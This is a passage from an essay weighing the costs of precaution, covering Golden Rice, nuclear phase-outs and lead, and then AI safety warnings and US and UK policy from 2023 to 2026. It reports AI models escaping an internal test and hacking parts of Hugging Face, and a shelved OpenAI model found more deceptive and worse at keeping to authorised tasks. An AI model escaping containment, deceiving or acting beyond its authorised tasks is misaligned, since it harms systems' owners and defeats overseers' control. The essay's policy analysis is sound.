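Comparing China with other countries gives a very different result. In sixteen countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme, the average rate fell from about 36 births per 1,000 people to 22 in 1998. The straight line for China was still at 28. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further.

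### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries, especially where families eat little besides rice. Scientists announced the first version in 2000. Greenpeace and other groups opposed it, arguing that its genes could spread to other rice and that better diets and vitamin capsules were safer remedies.

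In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay. They treated approval as hard to reverse, which may make it sensible to wait for more information even when the expected benefits exceed the costs. They then calculated how high Indian officials must have thought the rice's costs were if they considered waiting worthwhile. The answer was at least $199 million a year, which Wesseler and Zilberman interpreted as a measure of the opposition's power.

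That calculation assumes the rice was ready, which is the main point in dispute. The first version produced very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that gave disappointing yields. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that the added DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes and stunted its growth. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover had argued in 2016 that problems like these, rather than protesters, were the reason farmers still had no Golden Rice.

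Opposition and breeding problems can both explain part of the delay to Golden Rice. Regulators approve each insertion of new DNA separately, so breeders had to commit early to one line and lost years when it failed. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed excessive regulation for much of the delay, and fear of engineered crops had helped to produce those rules. If opponents were responsible for three of the ten years, and the losses were spread evenly, their share would be about 420,000 life-years, which is still a great deal of harm from a campaign against a food that no one has shown to be dangerous.

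In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. Farmers and campaign groups went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted planting until government agencies could prove that the rice was safe and met all legal requirements. At that time, Bangladesh had still not approved an application it had been considering since 2017.

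### What the arguments left out

In all these cases, people discussed the danger at length and hardly mentioned the harm the precaution would do. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Jarvis said the German debate had concentrated on electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". Song's equations left out the suffering of a woman forced to have an abortion. A court deciding whether Golden Rice is safe does not have to consider how many children will go blind without it.

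The people harmed also had little influence. Young children and Chinese villagers could not vote the policies out. Germans could, but 81% of them supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Nobody can tell which deaths were among the 1,100 a year caused by the extra coal smoke, so the victims' families had no reason to protest.

Jonas thought that people who wrongly believe a pessimist can often get the lost benefits later. That is true of some benefits, but not of lives. Policies can also be hard to reverse. China let all couples have two children from 2016 and three from 2021, yet its population began to shrink in 2022. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. According to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*, the German chancellor has since called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but restarting the plants seems unfeasible in the short term. However, World Nuclear News' *Former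 managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts considers a restart technically feasible. The restriction on Golden Rice is the easiest of the three policies to reverse, because farmers could plant the rice again soon after a court or government allowed it.

### When the reassurance was wrong

Decisions based on builders' assurances have had the same faults. For about 40 years Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the makers of leaded petrol, told Americans that the body coped naturally with small amounts of lead. Leaded petrol harmed young children most. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to it had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. Lead from exhausts also remains in the soil beside busy roads, long after cars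 stopped burning it.

Asbestos makers knew by the 1930s that asbestos dust was destroying workers' lungs. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work now kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide, and older buildings in many countries still contain asbestos.

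These deaths weaken the case for ignoring critics, though they don't make the German or Japanese closures less harmful. A government that had trusted builders on all these questions would have kept its reactors and approved Golden Rice, but it would also have gone on using lead and asbestos.

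## Warnings about AI and what governments and companies did, 2023 to 2026

Several people who build AI have warned about its dangers, whereas the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos spent decades assuring people that their products were safe. In September 2026 the leaders of four major AI developers called for slower progress. Warnings can win attention without producing proposals, most proposals never become law, and a law may do little to reduce the danger. By early December 2026 American politicians were talking constantly about catastrophic risks from AI, but Congress had passed no law about those risks.

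### Letters, a summit and two Californian bills

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter, so the letter was probably not why OpenAI had held off. Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced a new AI company that July.

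The one-sentence statement about extinction, published that May, is more likely to have influenced a government. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to it the next day and announced a summit on AI safety about a week later. But he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic before the statement came out, and he also wanted Britain to be a centre for AI. The warnings probably influenced the summit's agenda more than the decision to hold it.

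The 2023 summit's declaration had 28 signatories and was not binding. According to MeriTalk, it focused heavily on safety, whereas the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed voluntary measures led by industry. The 2023 summit still had some lasting results, including the International AI Safety Report and a British institute that tests new models.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries, which illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of one letter. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act binds companies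 and requires safety testing of the most powerful models. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, well before these warnings, and ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led negotiators to add rules for such models even without them.

California's AI legislation is the best example of warnings about catastrophe leading to binding law. SB 1047 would have required companies to take precautions against disasters before training the most expensive models. Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed a year later.

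SB 53 requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require the plans to be good. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.0015% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. The law gives outsiders more information, but it can reduce the danger only if someone uses that information to change how a company behaves.

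### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology firms. WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it. Officials then planned an order that would let the government examine the most powerful models before release.

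Trump intended to sign an executive order on 21 May setting up a voluntary review of AI models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks each phoned him the night before or that morning. They argued that even a voluntary review would slow American companies in their race with China, and Trump cancelled the ceremony. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks companies for access up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the industry had wanted about 14.

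Officials were worried about Mythos before they planned the order, and Geo News reports that this worry triggered it. The warning was also easier to check than most predictions of catastrophe, because Mythos already existed and trusted outsiders could test it. People could therefore assess the warning without deciding whether AI might one day kill everyone.

The association with extinction may even have hurt the proposal. Although the draft dealt mainly with cyberattacks, Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Critics who warn of the worst outcomes may therefore make it harder to win support for measures against smaller harms, at least among politicians who already distrust those critics.

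It is unclear how much the order improved safety. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, so a less careful company could refuse the review.

### A break-in and a batch of bills

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Buchanan wrote soon afterwards that many members of Congress were hurrying to propose safeguards in response.

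Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also replace some state laws on the same subjects, which could weaken protection in states with stricter rules.

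The break-in cannot have inspired the FRONTIER Act, because the Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies also had reasons other than fear of catastrophe to want a federal law. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that AI companies were already lobbying Congress in June because they faced differing state and local laws. Following one set of rules costs a company less than following a dozen, whether or not the rules make its models safer.

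The incident didn't produce agreement in the Senate either. On 29 July Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, postponed a vote on AI bills until September because the two parties had not settled their differences.

### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, so his warning was mainly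 about what competition might make it do later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as its developers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. That is over three times the median that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament for the period up to 2100. Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent AI under control. His statement about the plan may be more useful to a government than his percentage, which nobody can check, because an inspector could ask to see the plan.

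Dario Amodei published his own warning on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had been much faster since the summer. He also feared that more capable versions of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

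Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call for a slower pace, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

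Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a good argument about research, but legislators could also have used the time to set up an agency and train inspectors. In 2026 they were still arguing about who should do the inspecting. Amodei could answer that legislators would have wasted any delay because they lacked evidence that they needed it.

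The warnings clearly won attention. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that politicians who rarely joined debates about AI called for new rules in response to Coxon. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that on the evening of Amodei's essay he discussed a possible bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. However, they had been working on it since at least July, and most of the other main bills also predate the resignation:

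| Bill | When its sponsors first made it public | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Thune and Klobuchar's bill** | Earlier version in November 2023 | Require reasonable precautions against harm |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal's bill** | September 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess AI systems |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Draft in June 2026, bill on 23 July | Require audits and incident reports |
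| **AI Kill Switch Act** | 23 July 2026 | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | 3 September 2026 | Ban superintelligent AI |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | 9 September 2026 | Set standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |

Even the sponsors of the last bill, announced the day after Coxon resigned, cited the Hugging Face incident. Similarly, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill in a letter that said recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Solender thinks the warnings revived existing proposals, which seems right. The influence of the warnings can't be completely separated from that of the incident, since Coxon and Amodei both used the incident to support their case,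 and it might have faded from the news without them.

That week, on 9 September, Newsom signed the first state law with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. California's legislators must have approved it before Coxon resigned, because they finish their session at the end of August in election years.

### Trump, the Senate and the accord

Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. In posts quoted by WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever before requested regulation that could bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, also said he had never seen an industry ask for oversight, but he saw this as an opportunity and told the Associated Press that Washington was "pushing an open door".

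Amodei's wider agreement looked no easier to reach. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some basis for this, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Still, the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

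Meanwhile, senators discussed a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act's supporters might have expected a year earlier. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes proposals to make companies prove they were taking reasonable precautions, let government auditors test their products, and involve federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The negotiators also considered stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

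On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Public alarm had brought the senators together, but by 29 September their talks had stalled. Cruz said that the parties still disagreed and that his committee could not vote before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

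Later that day Trump met the leaders of six companies at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. The companies' signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to make sure any problems get fixed.

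Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both committed to using outside evaluators two weeks earlier. The accord's main achievement may have been to get similar promises from companies that had said less about safety, such as Meta.

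Trump had dismissed the warnings only 15 days before he signed, so he was probably responding to some kind of pressure. The meeting was supposed to address Americans' fears about AI, but voters were also angry about data centres, and the election was five weeks away. He could have wanted to calm people down even if he still thought the danger was a hoax.

### What the companies gave up

A company can reduce the danger without waiting for a law, but competition makes this harder. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. There is a case for this, because a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but if every company acts on that reasoning, none will pause.

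In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

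This is better evidence of reduced risk than any of the bills, because OpenAI withheld a specific model after finding a fault in it. But Jain's explanation referred to tests, not to anyone's warning. OpenAI might have made the same choice if Coxon had kept quiet, because a deceptive agent is also a bad product and the Hugging Face incident had just embarrassed the company. Earlier critics may have contributed by persuading companies to develop such tests.

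On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Some probably signed because they thought Anthropic was reckless, and others because they thought it was hypocritical.

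Twelve days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. These evaluators could reduce the danger in a way that a published safety plan cannot, because they can see whether employees follow the plan. But this will work only if Anthropic acts on the problems they find, and nobody outside the company can force it to.

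### Did early alarm speed up the race?

Some opponents of alarm think the people who warned about AI helped create the danger. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that they inspired entrepreneurs to build superintelligent AI by telling everyone it was possible and immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was a major donor to Yudkowsky's movement. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a conference in 2015, and both helped found OpenAI months later.

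The founders' words support much of this account. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Musk in an email later made public through a lawsuit that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023, he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but it is consistent with what he wrote in 2015.

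The case is weaker for DeepMind. One of its founders, Shane Legg, finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He already wanted to build advanced AI and feared it. The alarmed movement seems to have introduced DeepMind to a rich investor, which matters a great deal to a new company, but not to have given it the idea.

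Early alarm about AI probably brought the commercial race forward, though nobody has a good estimate of how far. OpenAI, founded partly out of that alarm, set off the race when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbots in the laboratory for longer. Somebody might well have built powerful AI anyway, because the earlier research did not depend on fear of extinction. Google started its own research group on neural networks in 2011, researchers in Toronto showed in 2012 how well such networks could recognise images, and a Google team published the design behind modern chatbots in 2017.

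Faster progress also has to be weighed against greater care. Amodei argues that a responsible company can make its rivals safer. He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low.

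Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of disaster would have been 10% without any warnings. If the warnings added two percentage points by speeding up AI development and removed three by prompting more safety work, they did good overall. If they added three and removed two, they did harm. The founding of OpenAI is evidence that the warnings added some risk by speeding up development, but not that they added more than they removed.

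Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might inspire the research they feared. He writes that they agreed this was plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh the harm. If he remembers correctly, they can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the result.

He also predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes instead of stopping it. Trump does want America to win the AI race, but he calls the catastrophic scenario a hoax, so fear of it can't be his reason. Critics still have cause to worry, because a government can believe what they say about AI's power and ignore their warnings about its dangers.

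### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed about 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

Opponents of data centres complain mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are present harms that people can see near their homes, so those measures shouldn't be counted as a success for people who warn about extinction. Politicians have also responded more quickly to these complaints than to warnings about extinction. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. No bill on catastrophic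 risk had got that far.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham's concern about self-improving AI closely matches Amodei's in September, but a parliamentary committee had also been pressing him that month for a British AI law. He indicated that international principles should come first, so Britain may have a compact well before it has its own binding rules.

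In Washington, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Other Democrats want a ban on superintelligence or compulsory shutdown switches. The party hasn't agreed which of these ideas to prioritise, or whether to create a special committee for AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose creating one because it would take the subject away from them.

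In an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, Cruz said he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes there, so they will need some Republican support. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump has already signed a voluntary accord, which doesn't require a vote in Congress.

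States could act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. A federal law that overrode these state laws could leave companies with weaker rules than they face now, even if Congress passed it in response to warnings of catastrophe.
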